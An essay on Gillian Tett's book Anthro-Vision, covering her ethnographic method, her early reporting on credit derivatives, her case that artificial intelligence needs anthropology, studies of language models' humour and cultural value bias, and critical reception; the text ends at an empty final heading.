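# Gillian Tett's Anthro-Vision and the case for "anthropology intelligence" alongside AI

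## The book and the method it teaches

*Anthro-Vision* is a 2021 book by the British journalist and anthropologist Gillian Tett about what the study of culture can add to business, finance and public policy. Anthropology is the social science that studies how groups of people live, what they believe and what they take for granted. Tett calls the understanding it provides "anthropology intelligence", a second "AI" for a world that already relies on artificial intelligence, big data and economic models. "Anthro-vision" is her name for the habit of looking at a problem as an anthropologist would, paying attention to its context.

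In 1990 Tett went from Cambridge to Tajikistan, then a Soviet republic, to do fieldwork for a doctorate on marriage rituals. She joined the *Financial Times* in 1993 and worked as a correspondent in the former Soviet Union, Europe and Tokyo. She later covered finance for the paper and warned early about the market for complex credit. *Fool's Gold* (2009), her history of the J.P. Morgan bankers who did much to create that market, made her widely known. She still writes for the paper and has been Provost of King's College, Cambridge, since October 2023.

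### The complaint about models

The book's preface, which the magazine SAPIENS published as *Introducing the Other “AI”* (2021), opens in a hotel in the Tajik capital in May 1992, with civil war in the streets outside. Marcus Warren, a fellow reporter, asked Tett what she had studied in the country before the war. She told him she had studied marriage rituals, and he asked what the point of that could possibly be. Tett presents the whole book as her answer to his question.

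Tett starts from a run of failures in which economic forecasts and polls were wrong, financial models broke down and consumer surveys misled the companies that paid for them. She calls these tools "incomplete" rather than useless, because people build them as if one set of parameters could capture the world and then use them without considering culture or context. These omissions do little harm while conditions are stable and the past is a good guide, but they start to matter when conditions change. In an interview with Thought Economics, she gives the example of the environment, which economists long treated as an "externality", a cost outside their models, and which companies left to the footnotes of their accounts.

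Tett compares this to walking through a dark wood at night with a compass. The compass may be excellent, but a walker who looks only at the dial will hit a tree. She calls this "tunnel vision", and the habit of glancing up and around "lateral vision". The walker still keeps the compass, and Tett likewise said on the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Anthro-Vision* podcast that anthropology should enrich economics, not replace it, comparing it to salt in food. This makes the proposal easy to accept but rather hard to test, because after almost any failure someone can point to context that the model left out.

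The book has ten chapters in three parts, one for each step of the method: making the strange familiar, making the familiar strange, and listening to social silence. Tett teaches mostly by example. *Better management through anthropology* (2022), a review in the magazine *strategy+business*, warns readers not to expect a how-to book.

### Three steps

All three steps rely on ethnography, which is long, close observation of a group and conversation with its members, often while living among them. In the book's first part, *Making the “Strange” Familiar*, Tett contrasts it with the usual scientific procedure, in which a researcher defines a problem and then devises a repeatable way to test an answer. An ethnographer tries to begin without deciding what is important, learns the categories from the people under study, and brings in theory later, when looking for patterns. The ethnographer then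 interprets what people are doing and what it means to them, and tries to draw large conclusions from a small number of cases. Tett grants that this irritates scientists who want data they can replicate at scale.

Making the strange familiar means immersion in a life unlike one's own. Tett's research plan for Tajikistan rested on an idea then popular in Western policy circles, that Islam and communism could not coexist and the Soviet Union would therefore break apart first in its Muslim regions. She told Intercontinental Exchange's podcast in 2021 that she lived in a mountain village, spoke Tajik, wore local dress, looked after goats, swept floors and watched weddings that went on for days. She found that the villagers had divided their lives, and even their physical space, into an Islamic sphere and a communist one, and felt no great strain between them. A wedding could include a drive to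 a statue of Lenin for photographs. When the union did break up, the first revolts came in the Baltic republics. Tett takes this as proof that she was right, but the evidence is weaker than that. Studying one village can show that an expected conflict was missing there, which was useful when outsiders assumed the opposite, but it cannot explain why Estonians or Lithuanians rebelled.

The book's commercial example is the Kit Kat bar, which Nestlé had struggled to sell in Japan. In 2001, as strategy+business retells it, marketing executives noticed that sales on the island of Kyushu jumped every December, January and February. Students there had connected the name with *kitto katsu*, roughly "you must overcome", and were buying the bars for luck before entrance exams. Nestlé rebuilt its Japanese marketing around the discovery, and by 2014 Kit Kat was the country's best-selling confection. The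 company could see from sales figures where and when something odd was happening, but to find out why, it had to be curious about the buyers and willing to drop the British idea of what the product was for.

The second step is to study one's own world in the same way. Tett likes the proverb that a fish cannot see water, and she suggests asking what a newly landed Martian would notice. She recommends becoming an "insider-outsider", someone who knows a group from within and can still see it as a stranger would. Her main case is General Motors, where three teams of engineers were trying and failing to design a car together in 1997. Managers blamed the language gap between Germans and Americans, or technical disagreements. Elizabeth Briody, an anthropologist working for the company, watched the teams and found that they disagreed about what a meeting was. The engineers from Opel, the German subsidiary,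 expected an agenda and decisions. The small-car group expected to share ideas and work on them, and the team from Saturn, another subsidiary, expected to build consensus. Each new meeting to settle the quarrel therefore made it worse. A questionnaire would probably have missed this, since nobody thought the word "meeting" needed defining. Briody's diagnosis came too late, and senior executives shut the project down, so the case is evidence that ethnography can find the cause of a problem but doesn't show that finding it leads to a solution.

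Tett returns most often to the third step, listening to social silence. She took the phrase from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, as she acknowledged in *Silos and silences* (2010), a paper for the Banque de France. It covers whatever a group does not discuss because the subject seems dull, obvious, embarrassing or taboo. One small example, from the Intercontinental Exchange interview, is a series of warehouse explosions investigated by Benjamin Whorf, a linguist who worked for an insurance company in the 1930s. Workers took care around full oil drums but smoked beside the ones labelled "empty", because the label led them not to think about the flammable fumes still inside.

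Tett defines social silence in two ways that do not quite match. Sometimes it is a topic nobody raises; elsewhere, as in the Thought Economics interview, it is the gap between what people say and what they do. The gap is easier to study, because an observer can record what people say, watch what they do and compare the two. To notice that a topic is missing, the observer needs another group or period for comparison, which is why this step comes last. In *Listening to social silence; or what anthropologists can teach us*, Tett uses the General Motors meetings as an example of silence, although in the book they belong to the second part. In practice, the third step seems to be more the purpose of the first two than a separate technique.

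### Shares, derivatives and the crisis of 2008

Tett's reputation rests on her work on credit derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate. The value of a credit derivative depends on whether borrowers repay, and a bank can use one to pass the risk of default to someone else. In 2004, while working on Lex, the *Financial Times*'s column of financial commentary, Tett compared what the City of London talked about with what earned its revenue. The City and the press talked about shares, but much of the money came from derivatives, which received almost no coverage. Gavi's *What’s the best way to tackle COVID and climate change?* describes a memo she sent colleagues in 2005, in which she argued that the paper should report on the submerged parts of a "Financial Iceberg", including credit and derivatives. She joined the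 capital markets team that year and, according to CounterPunch's *How Will Gillian Tett Connect With the Natives of the US Left?* (2011), sent its reporters to investment banking conferences to watch bankers in their "natural habitat".

Any analyst could have made the same revenue comparison. The anthropological part was that Tett, a journalist herself, asked why journalists chose the topics they did. Journalists want named people, events, quotations and figures they can check, and the stock market supplied all of these daily. The credit derivatives market grew slowly and was obscured by acronyms, with few public prices and hardly anyone willing to speak on the record. *Silos and silences* adds that the finance industry had split into departments, so insiders could not see the whole either, and Tett does not think the bankers were hiding anything.

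In *An Anthropologist on Wall Street*, published by the Society for Cultural Anthropology, Tett describes a 2005 conference in Nice for bankers who turned loans, many of them American mortgages, into securities for investors. It reminded her of a Tajik wedding, because a scattered group had come together to renew its ties, speak its private language and repeat a shared story about itself. In that story, banks had once kept their loans and suffered when borrowers defaulted, but now they could spread the risk across many investors, which made the whole system safer. Tett saw two contradictions. The instruments for spreading risk were so opaque that they added new risk, and products created in the name of free markets were too complicated to trade, so banks had no market prices for them and had to use models to guess their value. In the first couple of days, the speakers almost never mentioned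 the borrowers.

These observations are good evidence of why able people, mostly acting in good faith, did not question what they were doing. They are much weaker evidence of how large the losses would be, when they would come or where they would fall. Those questions depend on how the securities worked, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie explained in a 2009 essay on *Fool's Gold* for the London Review of Books. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, pools many debts and sells them in layers, with the lowest layer taking the first losses. The upper layers are safe as long as defaults happen singly, but if many debts default together, the losses can reach them. Analysts expressed the tendency to default together as a correlation, from 0 for no connection to 1 for perfect lockstep. The rating agency Standard & Poor's used a baseline of 0.3 for securities built on mortgages, the same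 figure it had first used for companies in a single industry. One specialist told MacKenzie that even 0.5 would have made many of these deals much less attractive, perhaps not worth doing. Nobody could have learned from the rituals in Nice that 0.3 was too low, and Tett, by her own account, could not yet follow the technical vocabulary.

Tett's later descriptions of how much she foresaw are generous; she told Intercontinental Exchange that the conference had enabled her to "predict" the crisis. The documents from before the crash are more cautious, though they do support her. In *The unease bubbling in today's brave new financial world*, a January 2007 column, she recalled suggesting a week earlier that the boom in structured finance might be feeding the exuberance of credit markets by adding leverage (borrowing). That August another finance writer, Felix Salmon (2007), rated her the best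 informed on derivatives and also remarked that, like many financial journalists, she was prone to bearishness. MacKenzie judged that she and her team were the only mainstream journalists covering credit derivatives in any detail, and that she saw the dangers "however imperfectly". Other sources therefore support the claim that the coverage moved early, but the claim that anthropology was the reason depends on Tett's own account.

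Other people gave similar warnings, using quantitative arguments. *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009) found that accounting models, which follow the flow of funds and debts through an economy, had helped economists anticipate the crisis, while the equilibrium models that dominated mainstream policy had not. The Levy Economics Institute, which works in the accounting tradition, forecast in April 2007 that American growth would slow almost to zero by 2008. Inside J.P. Morgan, some of the derivatives team objected as early as 1999 that mortgage debts were too correlated to package in this way, and the bank afterwards did few such deals. This record counts against any claim that only an anthropologist could have seen the trouble, but it fits Tett's narrower complaint quite well, since the models that included debt did better.

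Annelise Riles, another anthropologist, did fieldwork in derivatives markets. In a passage quoted by CounterPunch, she wrote that around 2002 she and her husband, also an ethnographer of finance, used to joke that their research had convinced them to keep their own money out of these markets. They did not press the point in public because they assumed nobody in economics departments or regulatory offices would listen. Ethnography therefore led to the same suspicion at least twice, which supports Tett's case. Riles's account also suggests that Tett's position at a newspaper mattered about as much as her training.

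None of this shows how often Tett's method succeeds. Warnings of financial trouble are common, and most of them are wrong or badly aimed. *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes how a group of influential economists before 2008 forecast a crisis that never came and drew attention away from the one that did. A fair test of Tett's method would also have to count the social silences that ethnographers took seriously but that turned out not to matter. Tett offers no such count, but she is open about her own failures. She told Intercontinental Exchange that she and other journalists had assumed that a command of words confers authority, and that this had made them slow to understand Donald Trump's appeal. In *Listening to Social Silence* (2021), written for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, she concedes that anthropological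 insights are hard to scale up and hard to communicate. Belton (2022), in *Tribal knowledge*, reports that she also acknowledges the risk of extrapolating from close-up detail.

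## Why Tett says artificial intelligence needs anthropology

In 2021, when Tett made this argument, "AI" usually meant software that finds patterns in large data sets and uses them to predict or classify. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of 2022. Tett told Thought Economics that AI is "an amazing tool" that will bring a lot of progress, and that people should keep a second kind of intelligence alongside it. In a webinar talk that June, *Why AI Needs Another "AI"* (2021), her slogan was that "a world drowning in AI needs a second AI".

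The slogan covers four claims that Tett tends to treat as one. The first is that AI finds correlations rather than causes. The second is that its data come from the past, so they mislead when the context changes. The third is that a model does not account for whatever its designers left out. The fourth is that designers share blind spots with the people around them. These claims need separate answers because some apply to any statistical tool, and because AI has changed considerably since 2021.

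### The four claims

In the Thought Economics interview, Tett objects that AI tools rest on correlations, so people need a knowledge of culture to make sense of what the tools find. A correlation is a tendency of two things to occur together, and if neither causes the other, the pattern can disappear without warning. The warning against relying on correlations is much older than AI, and Tett told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that economists often give it themselves. Anthropology is also not obviously the remedy. A company that wants to know whether a new web page increases sales can show it to randomly chosen customers and compare them with the rest. That experiment establishes a cause without any knowledge of culture, but it does not explain why customers respond as they do or suggest what to try next. Ethnography is better suited to those questions, as it was with the students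 buying Kit Kats in Japan.

Tett extends her complaint about models in changing times to big data sets, because the data come from the present or the recent past. An insurer's mortality table has the same weakness, and so does a language model, an AI system that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text, because its training text stops at some date. Developers now reduce the gap by letting chatbots search the web, but a search finds only what somebody has already published. An ethnographer can observe something nobody has written about yet, although fieldwork is slow and its findings age too.

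The strength of Tett's claim about omissions has changed most since 2021. She told Thought Economics that a model's inputs are "decisions", and that people tend to ignore everything beyond the boundary those decisions create. This describes a credit score or an economic forecast well, since somebody had to choose a short list of variables. The designers of a language model make no such list, and its training text includes much about weddings, manners, jokes and religion, which Tett said older models left out. The designers still decide which text to collect and which answers to reward, and they cannot collect what people never write down. The claim is therefore weaker for culture in general, but it still holds for the part of culture that Tett calls social silence.

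The book illustrates missing context with *Anatomy of an AI System*, Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's map of the labour and materials behind the Amazon Echo, the speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa. Rob Johnson, who interviewed Tett for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, recalled that the Museum of Modern Art had displayed the map and that it showed "ghost workers", the people whose hidden labour supports an apparently automatic system. He understood Tett to mean that a wider view would help Amazon's executives understand the true costs and benefits of what they were doing.

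The map illustrates lateral vision well, but the omission it reveals is different from the kind that makes a forecast wrong. An Echo can answer questions well even if its owner knows nothing about the people and materials behind it. Knowing about them matters for judging whether the product is worth what goes into making it and who bears the burden, but it gives no reason to expect the software to make mistakes. Tett's argument would be clearer if it separated these two complaints, since a bad forecast calls for a better model, while the problems behind the Echo may call for a different wage or a different supplier.

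Tett mostly discusses blind spots in leaders. She told Thought Economics that the higher people rise, the more they risk assuming everyone else thinks like them. In the podcast she borrows the phrase "model-based moral disengagement" from Daniel Beunza, an anthropologist of finance. He means that people can become so absorbed in a model that they no longer see what it does to others. Tett adapts her image of the walker in the wood to illustrate this, so that the walker with the compass now makes other people trip over the roots. She says the technology industry has the same problem. Her remedy, in the interview with Gavi, is to leave one's own fishbowl and ask the other fish what they think.

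Tett's example of a technology company that tried using anthropology is Jigsaw, a unit of Google that studies threats to open societies. Its researchers interviewed people who believed misinformation. Tett wrote about the work in *The human factor* (2021), a Financial Times essay on companies that use anthropology to balance what they learn from algorithms. According to a summary by the design consultancy Experientia, also titled *The human factor*, Jigsaw was combining anthropology with psychology, media studies and data science to develop tools that would "inoculate" internet users against misinformation. Beth Goldberg, a research manager at Jigsaw who had trained in political science, told Tett, "We can't do this just based on what we assume works. We need empathy."

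Jigsaw's project used interviews to complement data science, as Tett proposes. A company with more data than almost any other still thought it worth talking to people. It is unclear whether the interviews made the tools work better. To test that, Jigsaw would have to run a statistical experiment comparing tools designed with the interviews against tools designed without them.

### Humour as a test

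Tett chose humour as a test case that other people can check. In a *Financial Times* column in December 2021, she wrote that AI falls flat at it. Humour is a sensible choice because a joke usually depends on things the teller and the audience both know and do not need to state. She revised her judgement about twenty months later, in an August 2023 column, after chatbots had arrived and some artists had begun using them for improvised comedy. Its standfirst, as listed in Techmeme's *How LLMs are transforming computational humor* (2023), was "machines are getting better at making us laugh".

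Others shared Tett's view. Undark's *AI Can Make You Laugh. But Can It Ever Be Truly Humorous?* (2025) recalls that jokes once seemed so complex that an AI would need all the thinking ability of a typical human to recognise or produce them. It quotes the researcher Ori Amir, who thinks some kinds of humour have turned out to be easier for AI than driving a car safely. Christian Hempelmann, a computational linguist at East Texas A&M University, is more cautious. He argues in the same article that humour requires understanding social norms and when to break them, which is close to Tett's original position.

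The evidence on short written jokes is now against the 2021 column. In Joshi (2025), *Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor*, 174 people rated jokes by humans and by AI. They rated the two about equally, struggled to tell them apart, and liked the AI jokes more when they did not know the source. Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* describes an experiment in which people found memes by OpenAI's GPT-4o funnier on average than human ones, though humans still made the best memes.

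*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed picture of that gap at the top, using *oogiri*, a Japanese game in which players give a funny answer to a set topic. The researchers took 200 topics from two Japanese websites where users vote on the answers. For each topic, they collected the answers with the most votes, an average number and the fewest, and asked three models for one answer each. Four native speakers of Japanese rated every answer from 0 to 4 on six qualities, including "empathy", which means how easily a reader can relate to the situation and feelings in the answer.

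| Source of the answer | Funniness | Empathy | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.62 | 2.63 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.10 | 2.32 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 1.51 | 2.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 1.86 | 2.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Sakabe and colleagues conclude that the models perform between low- and mid-tier humans and notably lack empathy. The conclusion about empathy needs some care, because Gemini 2.5 Pro came very close to the average human answer on empathy and fell well behind only when compared with the winners. That is a hard comparison, since each winner had beaten at least nine other answers, and often a hundred or so, while the model had a single attempt. The more interesting result is that people's ratings of how funny an answer was depended most on empathy, while the models, when acting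 as judges, gave most weight to novelty. The models seem to have learned less about what a Japanese audience will recognise from its own life than about the need for a joke to be surprising.

Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, tested only the taste in humour of newer models. They used Cards Against Humanity, a deliberately rude party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card they can find. The researchers took 4,947 rounds from an online version in which a player had picked one card out of ten. They gave the same choices twice, in shuffled order, to Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. The models picked the same card as the player in 13 to 18 per cent of rounds, with Claude doing best. Random guessing would match the player's choice in 10 per cent of rounds.

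These low scores are weak evidence that the models misunderstand humour, because nothing else did much better. Always choosing the most popular card scored 19 per cent, and a program trained on human players' choices scored just under 20. One person's favourite rude joke is hard to predict, and Fettach and colleagues could not measure how often two people would agree.

The agreement among the models is harder to explain away. Pairs of models from rival companies chose the same card in 21 to 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than any of them matched the human player. This is partly because all five favoured certain positions in the list, but they also had similar preferences about subject matter. Cards about politics and society made up 14 per cent of the human choices but only 6 to 8 per cent of the models', and cards about identity made up 10 per cent of the human choices but only 3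 to 5 per cent of the models'. The study does not establish why, but developers may train their models to be careful with these subjects. If so, the models have taken on a social silence from the companies that made them.

Puns are a good test of the complaint about correlation, because many follow a template that a system can learn without getting the joke. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) asked seven language models whether short texts contained a pun. They compared results on a well-known collection with results on 128 puns they had gathered or written, each paired with a reworded version that was no longer a pun. They scored the answers out of 100, deducting for missed puns and false alarms. RoBERTa, a smaller and older model that they had trained on the well-known collection, scored 92.5 on that collection and 64 on the new material. GPT-4o's best scores were 93 and 87.

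RoBERTa's result is what Tett's argument predicts. The system had learned patterns that accompanied puns in one set of examples but were much less useful elsewhere. GPT-4o's performance fell far less, so the complaint has weakened as models have become more capable. It still applies, because the models often reported a pun even after its key word had been replaced with an irrelevant one such as "ukulele". All seven models are now old, and none of these studies covers jokes that work between two particular people at a particular moment. That kind of humour depends most on context and is also the hardest to test.

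### Whose values the answers carry

The claim about shared blind spots has held up best. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports an audit of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini using ten personal dilemmas, ten countries and seven languages. The audit scored 840 answers against the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and ways of life. On average, the models leaned 0.76 points on the study's scale towards individualism, which puts a person's own wishes ahead of those of the family or group. The lean was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. It was stronger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and reversed in dilemmas about authority at work. Marriage, the subject Tett's fellow reporter once asked her to justify, is therefore one of the areas where the models differ most from the people they advise.

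Japan was the only country where the models' answers were more collectivist overall than those people had given in the survey, which the study attributes to traditional stereotypes. Tett's warning about old data applies here. A model can learn a great deal about a country from text and still describe it as outsiders used to see it, because so much of the writing is old and the country has changed since.

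Older research suggests something similar. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study that compared five GPT models' answers with international survey data and found that the values in those answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2023 on models that developers had tuned with human feedback, which means that people rate answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Those models leaned towards the opinions of liberal, well-paid and well-educated Americans.

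Human feedback is one plausible way, though probably not the only one, for a small group's assumptions to get into a product that people use all over the world. In the 2026 audit, Claude and GPT-5.4 had almost the same degree of bias, although rival companies make them. Tett would expect this of developers who live and work among similar people. But the companies also train on much of the same text, a great deal of it English. That could produce the same result even if the developers had no blind spots, so the evidence supports Tett's description of the problem better than her explanation of it.

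There are two further reasons to be cautious about the numbers. First, a national average is not the right answer to a personal dilemma. A Nigerian who asks a chatbot whether to marry against her parents' wishes may be asking because she already knows what most people around her would say. Second, the lean is partly correctable, since all three models changed their answers substantially when the prompt named a country. Writing the prompt in the local language was less dependable. It made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and made no real difference to GPT-5.4's.

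The researchers found this bias with a questionnaire and a statistical comparison, the kind of tools Tett calls incomplete, rather than by living in a Nigerian village. This matters for her argument because it shows that learning how people in another culture think does not always take an ethnographer. A survey can show that a model's answers about marriage are far from what Nigerians report. It is much worse at showing what a particular family means by consent or obligation, which a developer would also need to know to improve the answers.

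### Interviews and fieldwork

Language models can also do some of an ethnographer's work. A chatbot can interview thousands of people at once in many languages, asking open questions and following up on the answers, and a model can then sort the transcripts by theme. This could help with a problem Tett admits, that anthropological insights are hard to scale up. A project like Jigsaw's could now interview far more people who believe misinformation than a small team could visit.

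A model used as an interviewer would bring the biases described above to its interviews. If it leans towards individualism on questions about marriage, it may ask a bride about her own wishes and miss the question her relatives think is important, or it may label their answers "pressure" when they would have said "duty". Readers of the summary who share the model's assumptions would not notice, because the categories would look natural to them. None of the studies above tested a model as an interviewer, so this is only a reasonable worry. Researchers could check it by having people from the community sort some of the same transcripts and comparing the results.

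Even excellent interviews leave a larger gap, because they record what people say, and much of Tett's method depends on comparing that with what they do. Elizabeth Briody had to sit in on the General Motors meetings to see why they failed. A good model might well detect from a recording that the engineers had different ideas of what a meeting was for, but somebody would first have to suspect that the meetings were worth recording.

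Tett gave the Institute for New Economic Thinking an example of how people come to look in the right place. An anthropologist ran out of money to travel and had to do her research in her own university's buildings, so she studied the janitors, whom she had walked past for years without speaking to. Tett thinks an economics student could learn at least as much about inequality and the labour market from the janitors as from classroom models, and that the two work best together. A chatbot could have interviewed the janitors, probably quite well, but someone would first have had to think of including them.

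## How reviewers and anthropologists received the book

Jeremy MacClancy (2021), professor of anthropology at Oxford Brookes University, wrote in *Times Higher Education* that Tett's case would have convinced him even if he had not already been an anthropologist. But he called the newness of business anthropology "one of its oldest tales", since anthropologists first tried to apply their work to commerce in the mid-nineteenth century. He thinks the past two decades may be different, mainly because of the banking crisis and the other failures of globalisation.

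Lucy Suchman, who worked as an anthropologist at Xerox's PARC laboratory, remarks in *Anthropology as Brand* on the "curiously reiterative media discoveries of anthropology" since the early 1990s. In the most popular of these stories, she helped create the green button on photocopiers, but UX Magazine's *Busting the Myth of the Giant Green Button* explains that this is a legend. Her argument was nearly the opposite of a one-button solution. She held that it is a false economy to introduce a machine as though nobody needed time to learn it, and that front-line workers usually bear the burden.

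MacClancy concedes that Tett's general points, including her three steps, are close to platitudes, but he values them because people who agree with them still fail to act on them. One of his favourite examples in the book is about repair engineers. Each machine developed quirks with use that the official manual did not cover, so the engineers swapped solutions over cheap lunches, which served as an unofficial manual.

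### The press and the journals

Reviews in the general press were mostly warm. The economist who reviewed the book for *The Times* complained that Tett was unfair to economists about "externalities" but compared her writing to John Kenneth Galbraith's, according to extracts on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer thought Tett came close to offering anthropology as a cure for everything, and said cynics might find her conclusions "a little blithe". Publishers Weekly (2021) called the book a "cogent survey". Adrian Furnham, in *Those Strange Tribes in Their Suits & Ties*, a review for *Literary Review*, found it a good read, full of "semi-anecdotal vignettes".

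Saanya Goyal Jain wrote the harshest review, in *The Baffler*, as excerpted by Book Marks. Jain argues that Tett drops ethnography for the conventions of the business book, and that anthropology has proved more powerful as a marketing tool than as anything else business has done for the social sciences.

Anthropologists reviewing the book for their own journals were kinder, but they worried that it oversimplified. Fernando Monge (2022), in the Spanish journal *Disparidades*, recommends it as an introductory text for school and university students. He likes that Tett uses ideas such as ritual, reciprocity and habitus (the dispositions people acquire from their surroundings) without heavy theory, and he notes that her bibliography covers professional fields that Spanish universities hardly teach. He also warns that a critical reader may find the book deceptively positive or simple. Sezener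 (2025), in *Gillian Tett, Anthro-Vision*, a review for a Turkish folklore journal, calls it a significant contribution to applied anthropology but says it lacks academic depth. Sezener particularly objects to treating anthropology as a "toolkit", which makes the discipline look useful but hides how it arrives at knowledge.

### Objections and replies

MacClancy's main complaint about the evidence is that Tett showcases successes and leaves out mediocre studies. He knows of some, including one whose final report was so puzzling that the company paid a colleague of his to translate it into something it could use. Sezener similarly says that the book's heavy reliance on anecdotes invites doubts about its validity.

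Simon Roberts, a business anthropologist who once ran an innovation lab at Intel, partly defends the book in his review for EPIC, an organisation for people who use ethnography in industry. He points out that Tett's account of Intel has "a sting in its tail". The company once gave its anthropologists senior backing and money for long exploratory projects, but they later became a scattered group with less influence. The General Motors study also came too late to save the car. So the book does contain failures, but in both cases the company failed to support or use good research. They don't address MacClancy's question about research that was itself poor.

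Jain doubts the successes for a different reason. She says the book's most concrete result does not belong to corporate anthropology, and Tett's other examples of making the world better are things that might have happened if somebody had listened. She may be thinking of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, a case that Macintyre (2021) retells with approval in *First, learn the language*. Health authorities in West Africa assumed that people would change their behaviour once they knew how the disease spread, but families went on embracing their dead, because failing to honour them was a disaster of another kind. Macintyre, an anthropologist herself, says that advice from Paul Farmer of Harvard and other anthropologists had a dramatic effect. That effect is hard to separate from the rest of a large international response, and the advice went to hospitals and health centres, so the case supports anthropology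 in public health more than hiring anthropologists in business.

Jain also suggests that people may not want another perspective, or may not care, in which case a better way of seeing will not help. Macintyre's own example fits this well, since Australian mining companies have had anthropological advice for years and disasters such as the destruction of the cave at Juukan Gorge happened anyway. Tett comes closest to replying in *Great tragedy of anthropology* (Caliskan, 2022), an interview for the *Journal of Cultural Economy*, where she says anthropologists should explain to companies and governments what they lose by ignoring culture. That is good advice when a company's mistake hurts the company itself, as Nestlé's misreading of Japan did, but it is much less persuasive when the mistake hurts somebody else.

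The ethical objection is that Tett is selling the discipline to organisations it usually criticises. MacClancy objects that a company may keep what it learns and use it only for profit, whereas a university anthropologist's findings are usually open to everyone, even when a government has paid for the work. Monge adds that anthropology has still not freed itself from its colonial past, which makes working for the powerful a sensitive subject. Jain asks whether a corporate anthropologist can tell powerful people the truth without being co-opted by them, and finds no answer in Tett's postscript to anthropologists.

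Tett offers a thin answer to this. According to Macintyre, she concedes in the postscript that many anthropologists would rather not help companies grow richer in an unequal world, but she points to the chance to influence policy. When Caliskan asked whether the book simply helps capitalists make more money, Tett said she knew that some people saw her as a sell-out, and that nobody can communicate what they think about the world "without some kind of a compromise with it". Genevieve Bell, the anthropologist who made Intel's programme famous, was more combative. In Times Higher Education's *They're watching you*, she called the accusation a failure of imagination and asked which university takes no money from complicated sources.

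*AI and Business Anthropology* (Artz and Gamwell, 2026) introduces an essay by Melissa Vogel that shows what the compromise can involve. Vogel led a study inside a technology company of why few of its roughly 13,000 engineers were using an AI coding tool. Only the most junior engineers found it useful. Experienced ones thought its output was at the level of an intern's and a waste of their time. Coding tools have improved quickly, so that verdict may be out of date, but Vogel's difficulty was with senior leaders who expected good news. She had to report the finding accurately while remaining someone they would invite to meetings. Such work puts the most pressure on the anthropologist, but it is also the kind Tett most wants. She told Belton that companies would do better to have anthropologists examine their own behaviour than their customers'.

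Other anthropologists doubt whether short corporate studies count as fieldwork. On his site CultureBy, the business anthropologist Grant McCracken admits that he and his colleagues work more or less "fleetingly", and that other anthropologists scorn anything less than long immersion. He argues that consultants return to the same terrain repeatedly, so their brief observations accumulate. Gamwell and Surles (2026), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, defend an even faster approach. They describe a consultancy that cut ethnography into two-week sprints to keep pace with software teams. Each sprint answered a small question that bore on an immediate decision.

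Whether two weeks is enough depends on the question. Macintyre recounts how Meg Kinney, working for a childcare company, used video of parents talking at home to find out why so many looked at its website but so few enrolled. The programme designers, mostly born before 1975, stressed education and reassurance, while younger parents wanted their children to become adaptable and resilient. A short study can plausibly find that, because the company already knew which decision it wanted to understand. Tett spent more than a year in a village in Tajikistan to discover that a conflict everyone expected was absent. She recommends long fieldwork but illustrates it partly with short studies, and she seldom points out the difference.

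The remaining objection is that much of the advice does not need an anthropologist. Margaret Heffernan, who reviewed the book favourably for the *Financial Times*, wrote that anthro-vision shows much that people can't see any other way, but she put "philosophy, literature and history" alongside it. Macintyre says that Tett's reading of corporate environmental pledges as partly a search for market advantage is hardly new, since activists have complained about greenwashing for decades. The reviewer for strategy+business thought the book's insights would not be news to most business leaders. Tett told Caliskan that studying anthropology puts "a chip in your brain" that changes how a person sees, but many historians would say the same of history. Unlike these other fields, anthropology involves a long stay among living people, though that is the part a busy executive is least likely to take up.

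A Cambridge contemporary of Tett's, who now works in public affairs in Brussels, thought she claimed too little. He wrote on the blog From the Heart of Europe that he finds anthropology a better guide to events than political science, but he questioned whether Tett, as a *Financial Times* journalist, can be a mere observer of high finance.

### Why anthropologists go unheard

Tett's own complaint is that anthropology's valuable ideas do not reach the people who could use them, which she calls the field's "great tragedy". She told Caliskan that this is partly the fault of others. Economics and computer science are louder and richer, and executives who think of Margaret Mead in the South Seas assume anthropology has nothing to do with them. But she also blames anthropologists. They tend to be suspicious of power, money and capitalism, rightly in her view, but this makes it hard for them to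 work inside companies. Fieldwork trains them to keep quiet and observe, which prepares them poorly for public speaking. They see life as ambiguous, while the public wants clear-cut answers. Most of them also keep to their own professional circle.

Tett's remedy is what she calls the domino theory of communication. In dominoes, one end of a new tile must match a tile already on the table, but the other end can be anything. Tett therefore starts with the Amazon jungle, which is what business people think anthropology is about, then moves to her Tajik village and finally to investment banks. Roberts places her among the discipline's "missionaries" rather than the "mandarins" who retreat into abstraction.

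Gamwell and Surles agree with Tett that anthropologists have withdrawn from public debate, at least in the United States. In the middle of the twentieth century, Mead and Ruth Benedict wrote for the general public. Later, academic anthropologists turned inward, as Tett says. From the 1990s, however, many anthropologists went into companies, where non-disclosure agreements hid their best work, and popular writers such as Malcolm Gladwell took over explaining culture to the public. On this account, working for business helped make anthropology invisible. This complicates Tett's case, because she wants anthropologists to be both more useful to companies and better known, and those aims can conflict.

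Gamwell and Surles think chatbots make the problem worse. A language model can produce a fluent analysis of a company's culture without anyone having done fieldwork there, and a manager who has never seen an analysis based on fieldwork may not notice the difference.

### Employers and students

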